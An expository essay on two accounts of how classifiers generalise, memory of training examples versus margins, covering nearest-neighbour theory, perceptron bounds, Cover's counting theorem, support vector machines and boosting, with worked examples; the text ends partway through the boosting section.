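# Memory versus margins: two accounts of how machine learning models generalise

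## What the memory account and the margin account say

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. A training algorithm builds the function from a training set of labelled inputs. The classifier is useful if it also labels new inputs correctly, and researchers have offered two broad explanations of why it often does. On the memory account, the model stores training examples and labels a new input according to the stored ones it resembles. On the margin account, training finds a boundary between the classes that is far from the training examples, and the boundary works on new inputs because of this distance. "Memory versus margins" is a way of comparing two lines of research, not the name of an established dispute, and some researchers have contributed to both.

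### Errors and the gap between them

Training error is the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source, in practice a set held back from training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. In their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) build their treatment on the identity that test error equals training error plus the gap, which they call a tautology. If training error is close to zero, test error is roughly equal to the gap.

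A classifier can have a small gap and still be useless. One that labels every photograph "cat" does about equally badly on old and new photographs, so its gap is close to zero. The field's terminology makes this easy to miss. Hsu (2020) points out in the conference slides *Discussion on generalization and margins* that researchers use "generalization error" for both test error and the gap. Users care about test error, while much of the classical theory puts limits on the gap.

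A classifier interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including any wrong ones. Its training error is then zero, so the gap between training and test error equals the test error. Modern neural networks come close to interpolating. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives their typical training accuracy as 95 to 100%, often with test accuracy of only 50 to 80%. When nearly every candidate model fits the training set, training error cannot explain why one does better than another on new data.

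### What a margin measures

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and answer with the highest. The margin of one example $x$ with correct label $y$ is the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other class:

$$\gamma(x, y) = f(x)_y - \max_{i \neq y} f(x)_i .$$

The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. With only two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a single score $f(x)$ is enough. Its sign gives the predicted class, and the margin is $y\,f(x)$, where $y$ is the true label.

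Raw margins are flawed because they depend on the scale of the model's parameters. This is true even of a linear classifier, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, whose boundary is a straight line in the plane and a flat surface in higher dimensions. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing any answers. Dividing the margin by the length of $w$ removes this effect. The result, $y(w \cdot x + b)/\|w\|$, is the distance from the example to the boundary, with a minus sign if the example is on the wrong side.

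For neural networks, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, use the general form

$$\bar\gamma(x, y) = \frac{\gamma(x, y)}{\|w\|_\star \, \|x\|_\dagger},$$

where the two factors below the line measure the size of the weights and of the input, and must grow at the same rate as the scores do. In a network with $L$ layers of the common ReLU type (each unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero) and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the scores by $2^L$. A product of one norm per layer grows at the same rate, so it will do as the divisor. So will other measures, which means that a network has no single normalised margin until someone chooses the norm. Nor is the result still a distance. The literal distance to the boundary is a separate quantity, which *Predicting the Generalization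 Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) defines as the smallest displacement of the input that produces a tie between two classes.

The maximum-margin classifier is the separating classifier whose smallest normalised margin on the training set is as large as possible. Hsu credits Vladimir Vapnik with defining it mathematically in 1979. With a constant term $b$ added, the problem is to minimise $\|w\|^2$ subject to $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1$ for every training example. The constraint holds the smallest raw margin at 1, so the smallest distance to the boundary is $1/\|w\|$, and minimising $\|w\|$ maximises that distance. The solution is a weighted sum of training examples. Those with non-zero weight are called support vectors, and they all lie exactly at the minimum distance. Examples farther out have zero weight, and deleting one does not move the boundary.

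### Three senses of memory

"Memory" is a looser word than "margin", and arguments about it often slide between three meanings.

In the memory account, the model keeps examples and compares new inputs with them. Domke's lecture notes, *Template Methods*, introduce this with a weather forecast. To predict rain under mixed cloud, the forecaster looks up all past days with mixed cloud and gives the most common outcome. That works when there are few possible inputs and many records. When the inputs are measurements, such as a temperature in kelvins, exact look-up may find no match. The nearest-neighbour rule instead uses the closest stored example, or takes a vote among the closest $k$. It requires no computation in training. The rule's accuracy depends on whether the chosen distance puts inputs with the same label near each other.

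In Feldman's informal definition, an algorithm memorises the label of a training example if the trained model predicts that label but would be unlikely to do so had the example been left out of the training set. The definition compares two training runs, regardless of how the model computes its answers, so it applies to a linear rule as well as to a look-up table.

People also say that a network "can memorise" to mean that it can fit arbitrary labels, which experimenters test by training it on random ones. A network that can do this may not do it on ordinary data, and even if it does, it may not classify new inputs by comparing them with stored ones. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 image classifiers from different random starting weights on the same random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen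 images they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another. If they had all given each unseen image the label of the closest training image, using the same measure of distance, they would have agreed on the unseen images too. The result does not rule out a weaker version of the memory account, in which each network has its own measure of distance that depends on its starting weights.

### Two claims about causes

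Read as a causal claim, the memory account is that a model gets a new input right because the training set contained similar examples with the right label, and the model's answer draws on them. If so, removing those examples should change the answer, and adding correctly labelled examples near a mistake should correct it. Accuracy should also fall as inputs get farther from the training data, by whatever measure of distance the model uses.

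Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes about the boldest version of this claim for deep networks. A kernel machine is a model of the form

$$y = g\Big(\sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b\Big),$$

where $K$ measures the similarity between the new input $x$ and training example $x_i$, $a_i$ is the weight of that example, and $g$ is an optional final transformation. Domingos proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error, yields a model of this form in the limit of infinitely small steps. Two inputs count as similar if small changes to the weights during training moved the model's outputs on both in the same way. He concludes that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples.

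The theorem is sound, but Domingos's conclusion claims more than the theorem proves. In an ordinary kernel machine, the numbers $a_i$ and $b$ are fixed once training ends, but in Domingos's formula they depend on the new input, as he notes. Describing a model as a store of examples rules out much less if the examples' weights can change with every input.

The margin account puts the cause in the position of the boundary. If every training example lies well clear of it, then a new example that differs somewhat from the old ones will still tend to fall on the correct side. The claim is comparative: among classifiers that fit the training set, those with larger normalised margins should have lower test error, and training that enlarges the margin should reduce it. For linear classifiers there is a theorem in this spirit. Suppose every input has length 1 and some linear classifier separates the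 classes perfectly. Rakhlin, in lecture slides on overfitting, states that several training procedures then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}] \leq \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ is the largest margin that any $w$ of length 1 achieves on the sample. With 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.1, the expected error is at most 1%. With a margin of 0.01 the bound rises to 100% and carries no information. The number of dimensions appears nowhere, so the guarantee is the same for ten measurements per input as for ten million.

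An upper bound on the error based on the margin doesn't show that the margin causes the error to be low. A classifier with a tiny margin may do very well even though its guarantee is useless, and then something else must explain its success. Farhang and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the normalised margin always controls performance on new data and whether it ever does. One counterexample is enough to answer no to the first question, and one clean positive case is enough to answer yes to the second. The two answers can differ, and a good deal of apparent disagreement about margins comes from treating the questions as one.

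### Three points in the plane

A small example shows how the two accounts can predict different labels for the same input. The training set has two positive examples, at $(1,0)$ and $(3,4)$, and one negative example, at $(-1,0)$. The new input, or query, is $(-0.5, 4)$.

The query is 3.5 from $(3,4)$, about 4.03 from $(-1,0)$ and about 4.27 from $(1,0)$. The closest example, $(3,4)$, is positive, so the nearest-neighbour rule classifies the query as positive.

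The maximum-margin classifier has $w = (1,0)$ and $b = 0$. Its boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$, at distance 1 from both $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, which are the support vectors. The point $(3,4)$ is at distance 3 and does not affect the boundary. The query lies half a unit to the left of the line, so the classifier labels it negative.

Now delete one positive example at a time and apply both rules again.

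| Training set | Nearest-neighbour answer | Maximum-margin line | Maximum-margin answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three points | positive | $x_1 = 0$ | negative |
| Without $(3,4)$ | negative | $x_1 = 0$ | negative |
| Without $(1,0)$ | positive | $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ | positive |

Each deletion flips one rule's answer but not the other's, because the two rules depend on different training examples. The nearest-neighbour rule uses the example closest to the query, which can vary with the query, while the maximum-margin line always depends on the same examples, those closest to the opposite class. Here the example that fixes the line, $(1,0)$, is the one farthest from the query. The three points are not enough to determine which rule is right about $(-0.5, 4)$, since that depends on where the rest of the positives and negatives lie.

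The same deletions show why label memorisation is poor evidence for the memory account. Both rules still label $(3,4)$ positive when it is removed from the training set, but they label $(1,0)$ negative when that point is removed. Both therefore memorise the label of $(1,0)$ but not that of $(3,4)$, although one rule looks up examples and the other draws a line.

Hsu describes a result for two classes drawn from overlapping round clouds. When the number of dimensions is much larger than $n \log n$, all $n$ training examples are very likely to be support vectors. Deleting any example then moves the boundary, so an experimenter can no longer tell the rules apart just by checking which examples matter at all, and has to compare how much each one matters for a given query.

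### When both accounts fit one model

The accounts do not exclude each other. Even the maximum-margin line above is a comparison with stored examples, if one cares to write it that way. Its $w$ is half of $(1,0)$ minus half of $(-1,0)$, so the score of a query $x$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1,0)\cdot x \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(-1,0)\cdot x ,$$

which comes to $-0.5$ for the query $(-0.5, 4)$. This is Domingos's formula with the dot product as the similarity, and with a weight of zero for $(3,4)$. Storing examples therefore cannot be what separates the accounts. They differ over which examples get weight, and over whether similarity or clearance explains the success.

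Trained networks can fit both descriptions at once. In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) used the values in a network's last hidden layer as coordinates for each image. They fitted a nearest-neighbour rule with 30 neighbours and a support vector machine, the standard maximum-margin method, to those coordinates and compared their answers with the network's own. In the first version of the paper, the deepest network and the nearest-neighbour rule gave the same label to 99.98% of test images of handwritten digits (MNIST), and to 99.71% and 98.1% on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The later version adds the support vector machine, which also matched the network very closely. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that networks that generalise well behave like nearest-neighbour rules in a space they have learned. A supporter of the margin account could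 cite the same results. If training has pulled the classes into tight, well-separated clusters, almost any sensible rule will give the same answers, so the agreement is weak evidence about which rule the network resembles.

A useful test must include cases where the predictions differ. In the plane example, the two rules disagree only in the wedge where $x_1 < 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 3$. Both rules have the same error on any test set with no points in that wedge, however large the set is.

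Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed an experiment around this difficulty for a related pair of learners. An exemplar learner classifies items by their overall similarity to stored cases. A rule learner uses as few features as will separate the classes, which is not the same as maximising a margin. Suppose the training set has a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple diamond labelled "fep", and the test item is a green circle. The rule learner uses colour and labels the circle "dax". The exemplar learner does the same, because the circle matches the dax in colour and has nothing in common with the fep. Suppose a purple circle, also labelled "fep", is then added to the training set. The rule learner still labels the green circle "dax", with more support than before because the new example shows that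 shape does not matter. The exemplar learner now has equal support for both labels, because the green circle matches one dax in colour and one fep in shape. Accuracy on green circles therefore separates the two learners only when the purple circle is in the training set.

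## Nearest neighbours and the perceptron, 1951 to 1967

The oldest guarantees for the two accounts concern two very simple learners, the nearest-neighbour rule and the perceptron. The perceptron is a linear classifier that goes through the examples one at a time and moves its boundary after each mistake. By the late 1960s mathematicians had proved that both learners can work on new data, under very different assumptions.

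### The nearest-neighbour rule with unlimited data

Fix and Hodges (1951), in *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for a US Air Force medical school, studied how to decide which of two populations an observation comes from. The usual approach was to assume a formula for each population, such as a bell curve, and estimate its constants from data. Fix and Hodges wanted methods that assume no formula. One such method takes a vote among the $k$ stored examples closest to the observation. If $k$ grows without limit as the number of examples $n$ grows, but $k/n$ shrinks to zero, the vote includes enough examples to average out chance, and those examples stay close to the observation. The error then approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. This result does not cover small samples, which Fix and Hodges (1952) studied in a second report, also titled *Discriminatory Analysis*.

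The lowest achievable error, $R^*$, is often above zero because the input may not determine the label. For example, it may rain on only one of two days with identical cloud. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ has the first of two labels. The best guess is the more likely label, which is wrong with probability $r(x) = \min(\eta(x), 1-\eta(x))$, and $R^*$ is the average of $r(x)$ over all inputs.

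Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied the rule that copies the label of the single closest example. They proved that with unlimited data its error $R$ satisfies

$$R^* \leq R \leq 2R^*(1 - R^*).$$

The proof is short. As the training set grows, the closest stored example gets arbitrarily near the query, so if $\eta$ varies smoothly it has almost the same value at both points. The stored label and the query's true label are then like two independent tosses of the same biased coin. The rule is wrong when the tosses differ, which has probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$, or equivalently $2r(1-r)$. Averaging over inputs gives

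$$R = \mathbb{E}[2r(1-r)] = 2R^* - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r^2] \leq 2R^* - 2(R^*)^2,$$

because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. The lower limit holds because $r$ is never above one half, which makes $2r(1-r)$ at least $r$.

Domke works through a case in which the inputs form a checkerboard of two classes and chance flips 15% of the labels. The best possible error, $R^*$, is therefore 15%. The one-neighbour rule is wrong when exactly one of the two labels, the neighbour's or the new input's, has flipped, so its error is $2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 = 25.5\%$. This equals the theorem's upper bound because the noise is the same everywhere. If instead a fair coin decided the labels of 30% of inputs and the other 70% had no noise, $R^*$ and the one-neighbour error would both be 15%, because every way of guessing a coin toss is wrong half the time. When $R^*$ is 1% the upper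 bound is 1.98%, and when $R^*$ is zero the rule's error falls to zero in the limit.

The excess over $R^*$ thus comes from trusting one noisy stored label, which is why a growing vote removes it. (Much later, researchers found neighbour rules that fit every noisy label and still approach $R^*$.)

The smoothness condition is unnecessary for inputs that are lists of numbers. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) recounts that Cover and Hart worked in general metric spaces, meaning any collection of objects with a distance between them, but they needed a continuity assumption. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, credits Charles Stone with implicitly removing that assumption and adds a short proof of his own that covers every distribution. The theorem concerns the error averaged over training sets. If every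 input were identical and ties went to the earliest example, the rule would always predict the first stored label, and its error would depend on which label that was. Devroye shows that when no single input value has positive probability, the error of the rule built from an individual training set also converges to the predicted value.

### Why the guarantee weakens in high dimensions

The proof depends on the query having a close neighbour, which can require an enormous number of examples. If the range of each coordinate is divided into ten parts, two coordinates give 100 cells, which a modest dataset can fill, but twenty give $10^{20}$. Domke shows the same difficulty using distances. Between points drawn uniformly at random from a high-dimensional unit cube, the squared distance divided by the number of dimensions is nearly always close to 1/6. The nearest stored example is then almost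 as far away as the farthest, so its label is poor evidence about the query. In his checkerboard experiments without label noise, the one-neighbour error at a given training set size rose sharply as the number of dimensions increased from one to six. With the 15% label noise, the error was still visibly above $R^*$ at 8,192 examples, even in two dimensions.

Hastie and Tibshirani, in *Discriminant Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression*, attribute nearest neighbour's errors in high dimensions to the assumption that class probabilities are constant within the neighbourhood. The assumption fails there because the neighbourhood has to be large to contain any examples. They estimate the direction of the local boundary and narrow the neighbourhood across it, so that fewer of the voting examples come from the other side. This is a compromise between the two accounts, since the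 stored examples vote but the estimated boundary determines which of them count as close.

How well the rule works depends on how many dimensions the data actually vary in. If 99 of 100 coordinates never change, they add nothing to any distance, and the rule behaves as it would with one coordinate. Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, which by the cell-counting argument is far too many for the rule to work, yet Domke reports that a ten-neighbour vote over 60,000 of them has an error of only about 5%. The pixels of a digit vary together, so the images occupy a small part of the space.

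### The perceptron and its mistakes

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in 1957. As Hardt and Recht describe it, the machine had 400 photosensors, read images of 20 by 20 pixels and sorted them into two classes by the sign of a linear score. For labels $y = \pm 1$ and a boundary through the origin, the training procedure is:

1. Start with all weights at zero, $w = 0$.
2. Take the next example $(x, y)$ and compute $y\,(w \cdot x)$.
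3. If the result is positive, the answer is right, so leave $w$ alone. Otherwise replace $w$ with $w + yx$.
4. Keep cycling through the examples until a full pass produces no mistakes.

Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to each input accounts for a constant term. Each correction raises $y\,(w \cdot x)$ for the corrected example by $\|x\|^2$. That may not be enough to classify the example correctly, and the change can cause errors on other examples, so it isn't obvious that the procedure ever stops.

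The perceptron stops at any boundary that separates the examples, whatever the margin, as the three points from the previous section show. If it starts with the positive example $(1,0)$, it sets $w = (1,0)$, classifies the other two points correctly and stops at the maximum-margin line. If it starts with $(3,4)$, it sets $w = (3,4)$ and again has no errors to correct. This second boundary is 0.6 from $(1,0)$, compared with 1 for the maximum-margin line, and it labels the query $(-0.5, 4)$ positive instead of negative.

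Novikoff's 1962 paper *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* used the margin to bound the number of mistakes the perceptron can make during its search. Suppose every input has length at most $R$ (here a radius, not an error), and some vector $u$ of length 1 separates the classes with margin $\gamma$, so that $y\,(u \cdot x) \geq \gamma$ for every example. The proof, which Hardt and Recht reproduce for a slight variant, follows $w$ through $M$ mistakes and measures its growth in two ways.

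Each mistake adds $yx$ to $w$ and so increases $u \cdot w$ by at least $\gamma$. After $M$ mistakes, $u \cdot w \geq M\gamma$.

The length of $w$ grows more slowly. After a mistake,

$$\|w + yx\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 2y\,(w \cdot x) + \|x\|^2 \leq \|w\|^2 + R^2,$$

because the middle term is zero or negative whenever the answer was wrong. After $M$ mistakes, $\|w\| \leq R\sqrt{M}$.

Since $u$ has length 1, $u \cdot w$ cannot exceed $\|w\|$. Therefore $M\gamma \leq R\sqrt{M}$, and

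$$M \leq \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2 .$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of dimensions or how many times it cycles through the data. The limit can be very loose. For the three points in the plane, it is 25, but the perceptron made only one mistake. In the variant that Hardt and Recht analyse, the perceptron also updates its weights after right answers whose score is below 1. This raises the limit to $(2 + R^2)/\gamma^2$, which is 300 for $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

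### From mistakes in training to errors on new data

So far this is a result about training. Hardt and Recht trace the step to new data to a 1974 book by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, and think the argument is probably a decade older. It starts with $n+1$ examples drawn at random from the same source. A model is trained on $n$ of them and tested on the one left out. Any of the $n+1$ could equally well have been the new example, so the expected test error is the average over all choices of the left-out example.

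Now imagine training on all $n+1$. An example on which the perceptron never made a mistake never changed $w$. Training without it would therefore have gone through the same steps and ended with the same $w$, which labels it correctly. Only the examples that caused a mistake can be errors when left out, and there are at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ of those. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}] \leq \frac{1}{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2\right],$$

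with $R$ and $\gamma$ measured on $n+1$ examples. For inputs of length 1 this is essentially the margin bound that Rakhlin states, with its expected error of about 1% for a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 examples.

The argument is as much about memory as about margins. The final $w$ is a sum of the examples that caused mistakes, each multiplied by its label and counted once per mistake, so the perceptron too scores a query by comparing it with examples it has kept. A wide margin ensures that it keeps few examples. A perceptron that made 100 mistakes on 10,000 examples can have memorised at most 100 labels, in Feldman's sense of the word, because it would have got the other 9,900 right without training on them.

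### How many arbitrary labels a linear classifier can fit

The perceptron's guarantee requires some boundary to separate the classes. The existence of such a boundary means less if one would often exist by chance. Cover (1964) worked out how often this would happen in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a year before the journal article that made the result well known.

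Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, with no $d$ of them linearly dependent, and count the ways of labelling them that a boundary through the origin can produce. Call the number $C(N,d)$. When one more point arrives, every labelling counted so far extends to it in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some boundary that produces the labelling can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so

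$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Dividing this count by the $2^N$ possible labellings gives the share that a linear classifier can fit, which equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. Up to $N = d$ the classifier can fit every labelling. At $N = 2d$ it can fit exactly half of them, and in high dimensions the share falls steeply around that point. With 100 dimensions, it can fit nearly all labellings of 150 points and half the labellings of 200. For 250 points, the approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a share below one in a thousand. Cover therefore puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two patterns per adjustable weight.

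This matters to the memory account because it shows that a single flat boundary can store arbitrary labels without a table of examples. It also matters to the margin account, since separating a training set of fewer than about $2d$ examples is not by itself evidence that the boundary will generalise.

The width of the margin still limits which labels a boundary can fit. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and there are enough dimensions for a boundary to fit them every time. No classifier can predict fresh coin tosses better than half the time, so the bound on expected test error cannot be below 50%, and the average of $(R/\gamma)^2$ must be at least $(n+1)/2$. For 10,000 inputs of length 1, that average is at least 5,000, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.014. Random labels therefore cannot typically allow a margin of 0.1 on that many examples, however many dimensions there are.

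Cover also asked when the training examples determine the label of a new point. He called the point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training set give it different labels. For random labellings in high dimensions, his formulas imply that almost every new point is ambiguous when there are up to two training examples per dimension. Beyond that, the probability of ambiguity is about $1/(\alpha - 1)$ for $\alpha$ examples per dimension, so about 11% of new points are still ambiguous at ten per dimension. Cover noted that his analysis left out the "bunching according to category" in real data and the tendency of training methods to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between the classes. The memory account relies on the bunching and the margin account on the gap, so his calculation describes a linear classifier that benefits from neither.

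The count also leaves out any structure in the inputs. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends it to data that occupy a small part of the space. If the inputs fill flat 20-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional pixel space, the capacity by its definition is 40 points, compared with 1,568 under Cover's formula. Such structure therefore limits a linear classifier's freedom to fit arbitrary labels, and it also brings the nearest neighbour closer.

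### What each guarantee assumes about the data

Both guarantees assume that the training examples and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source. Devroye's form of the nearest-neighbour theorem assumes only this and that the inputs are lists of numbers, but it gives no error bound for any particular number of examples. The perceptron bound gives a figure for 10,000 examples, but it assumes much more about the data, including that a boundary separates the classes. If the same input appears with both labels, no such boundary exists and the bound doesn't apply. The nearest-neighbour theorem still applies because $R^*$ includes the error caused by such noise.

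It is easy to build data that suit only one of the rules. No straight line separates the checkerboard, so a perceptron that sees enough of it never stops changing its weights, while the one-neighbour rule learns it given enough examples. The perceptron does better when each input has 20 coordinates and length 1, with a first coordinate of 0.1 for positive examples and −0.1 for negative ones, and the other 19 pointing in a random direction. The margin is 0.1, so a perceptron trained on 10,000 examples has an expected error of at most about 1%. With the same examples, the nearest neighbour has the wrong label more than a third of the time, because a difference in class adds only 0.04 to the squared distance between two inputs. The typical squared distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.5, nearly all of it from coordinates unrelated to the label.

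Minsky and Papert (1968), in *Linear Separation and Learning*, describe a case in which the neighbour rule fails. Each string of bits is labelled by whether it contains an even number of ones. Changing any one bit changes the label, so a string's closest possible neighbours all belong to the other class. If the training set is a random half of all 20-bit strings, the chance that it contains none of a new string's 20 closest neighbours is below one in a million, so the rule mislabels almost every new string. The perceptron also fails, because no linear boundary on the bits separates the classes.

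Hardt and Recht recall that practical researchers responded to examples like this one by adding the missing combination of bits as an extra input and continuing to use linear methods. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the product of all the bits gives the class. With that product as the only coordinate, both rules classify every input correctly after one example of each class, though neither theorem helps to find that coordinate.

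## Support vector machines and boosting, 1992 to 2017

One well-chosen coordinate can make a hard problem easy, but someone has to find it. The alternative is to add every product of inputs up to some size and fit a linear boundary to all of them. Support vector machines do this and still predict well on new data, even though Cover's count shows that a linear classifier with more coordinates than examples can fit any labels. So does boosting, which uses the outputs of many small classifiers as its coordinates. In the 1990s the leading explanation for both was the margin.

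### The support vector machine

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, showed how to find the maximum-margin boundary in such an expanded space without writing out the coordinates. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, then allowed for training sets that no boundary separates. Let $\phi(x)$ be the expanded list of coordinates. The machine minimises

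$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b) \geq 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \geq 0 .$$

Each $\xi_i$ is the amount by which example $i$ falls short of the required score of 1, and the constant $C$ sets the penalty for falling short. If the classes are separable and $C$ is very large, the solution is the maximum-margin classifier.

The problem has an equivalent form, its dual, with one unknown $\alpha_i$ per training example instead of one per coordinate. Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, write it as maximising

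$$\sum_i \alpha_i - \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,y_iy_j\,K(x_i,x_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\alpha_iy_i=0,\quad 0\leq\alpha_i\leq C,$$

where $K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ is the kernel. The score of a new input is then

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)+b .$$

The expanded coordinates now appear only inside $K$, which often takes little computation. For images of 256 pixels, $(x\cdot x'+1)^4$ equals the dot product of two vectors whose coordinates are all the products of up to four pixels, suitably scaled. Cortes and Vapnik estimate that these vectors have about a billion coordinates, but the calculation takes only one dot product over 256 numbers, an addition and a fourth power.

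In this form the machine is a memory of examples selected by a margin rule. Only the support vectors have $\alpha_i$ above zero, and they now include examples that fall short of the required margin as well as those exactly at it. Each adds its label to the score in proportion to its similarity to the query. With the popular kernel $K(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, similarity decreases with Euclidean distance, and for small $\sigma$ only the stored examples nearest the query contribute noticeably.

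A support vector machine can keep only a small fraction of its training examples. Cortes and Vapnik trained one classifier per digit on 60,000 handwritten digits, and each kept between 989 and 2,765 images as support vectors. Together the ten classifiers had a test error of 1.1%. The examples with the largest weights are atypical of their class. Boser and colleagues found meaningless and ambiguous images among them, and test error fell when they deleted those images and retrained.

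### Guarantees from support vectors and from the margin

The leave-one-out argument that used the perceptron's mistakes to bound its test error also applies to support vector machines. A left-out example can be misclassified only if it is a support vector, so the expected test error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by $n+1$.

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* prove a companion bound for separable classes. Let $\gamma$ be the margin and $D$ the diameter of a ball that contains all the inputs. Since $w=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i$ and every support vector has a score of exactly 1 in the right direction,

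$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}=\|w\|^2=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)-b\sum_i\alpha_iy_i=\sum_i\alpha_i .$$

The margin thus fixes the total weight that the support vectors share. Now delete one of them, with weight $\alpha$. The maximum of the dual falls by at most $\alpha^2D^2/2$. If the retrained machine gets the deleted example wrong, the maximum must also have fallen by at least $1/(2D^2)$, which forces $\alpha\geq 1/D^2$. A total weight of $1/\gamma^2$ has room for at most $D^2/\gamma^2$ such examples, so

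$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}]\leq\frac{1}{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\text{number of support vectors},\ \frac{D^2}{\gamma^2}\right)\right].$$

Chapelle and Vapnik use the radius $R$ of the ball, which gives the ratio $R^2/\gamma^2$ familiar from the perceptron. One quantity in the minimum counts the training examples the machine stores and the other measures the margin. The number of coordinates appears in neither.

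Cortes and Vapnik tested how much the number of coordinates matters on 7,300 postal digits, using products of up to seven pixels.

| Largest product | Coordinates (approx.) | Support vectors per classifier | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 256 | 200 | 12.0% |
| 2 pixels | 33,000 | 127 | 4.7% |
| 3 pixels | $10^6$ | 148 | 4.4% |
| 5 pixels | $10^{12}$ | 175 | 4.3% |
| 7 pixels | $10^{16}$ | 190 | 4.3% |

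Increasing the number of coordinates from a million to ten million billion raised the number of support vectors by about 30% and did not increase the test error. The support-vector bound was at most 3% for each single-digit classifier, and the actual errors were at most 1.5%. The errors in the table are higher because they count mistakes by the ten classifiers combined. Kowalczyk's *Sparsity of data representation of optimal kernel machine and leave-one-out estimator* extended the bound to soft margins and to a broad class of other kernel methods. The bound is useless when every training example is a support vector.

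The margin ratio does worse as a numerical prediction. When Chapelle and Vapnik trained machines on 317 digits at a time, $R^2/\gamma^2$ ran into the thousands, far above the number of examples. Its lowest point still picked out the best value of $\sigma$, so it had some use as a guide. They got much closer to the true error with a formula for what happens when support vector $p$ is left out:

$$y_p\left[f(x_p)-f^{(p)}(x_p)\right]=\alpha_p S_p^2 .$$

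Here $f^{(p)}$ is the machine trained without the example, and $S_p$ is the distance from $x_p$ to the nearest constrained weighted combination of the other support vectors. The formula holds if the remaining support vectors keep their status when the example is removed, which is usually only roughly true. Even so, the predicted error curves were almost identical to the measured ones on the digits and on a noisy breast cancer dataset.

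The left side of the formula is the amount by which an example's own presence in the training set raises its margin, which is close to Feldman's idea of label memorisation. A support vector that lies near a combination of the others has a small $S_p$, so the machine can store it with a large weight without depending on it to predict its own label. Chapelle and Vapnik concluded that generalisation is "not only due to margin". Steinwart, a mathematician at Jena, found that when labels are noisy, many margin bounds predict poorly at any sample size, contrary to the common defence that they are loose on real datasets but become accurate on very large ones.

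### Boosting and the falling test error

Boosting builds a classifier from many weaker ones, often decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of questions about the input and gives a label at the end of each path, called a leaf. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, runs as follows for two classes:

1. Give all $n$ training examples equal importance.
2. Train a base classifier $h_t$ on the examples as currently weighted, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be its weighted error.
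3. Give it the vote $v_t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$, which is larger for a smaller error.
4. Raise the importance of the examples that $h_t$ got wrong, lower that of the rest, and return to step 2.

The final classifier takes the sign of $\sum_t v_th_t(x)$. Each round adds another tree, so a theory that judges a classifier by its size predicts that test error will eventually rise. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) describes a run on a benchmark of 26 letters in which test error fell instead. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds of boosting, the training error was already zero and the test error was 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the combined classifier had more than two million nodes and a test error of 3.1%, so the later rounds had improved something that training error does not measure.

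Their answer was the margin of the vote. For two classes it is

$$\text{margin}(x,y)=\frac{y\sum_tv_th_t(x)}{\sum_tv_t},$$
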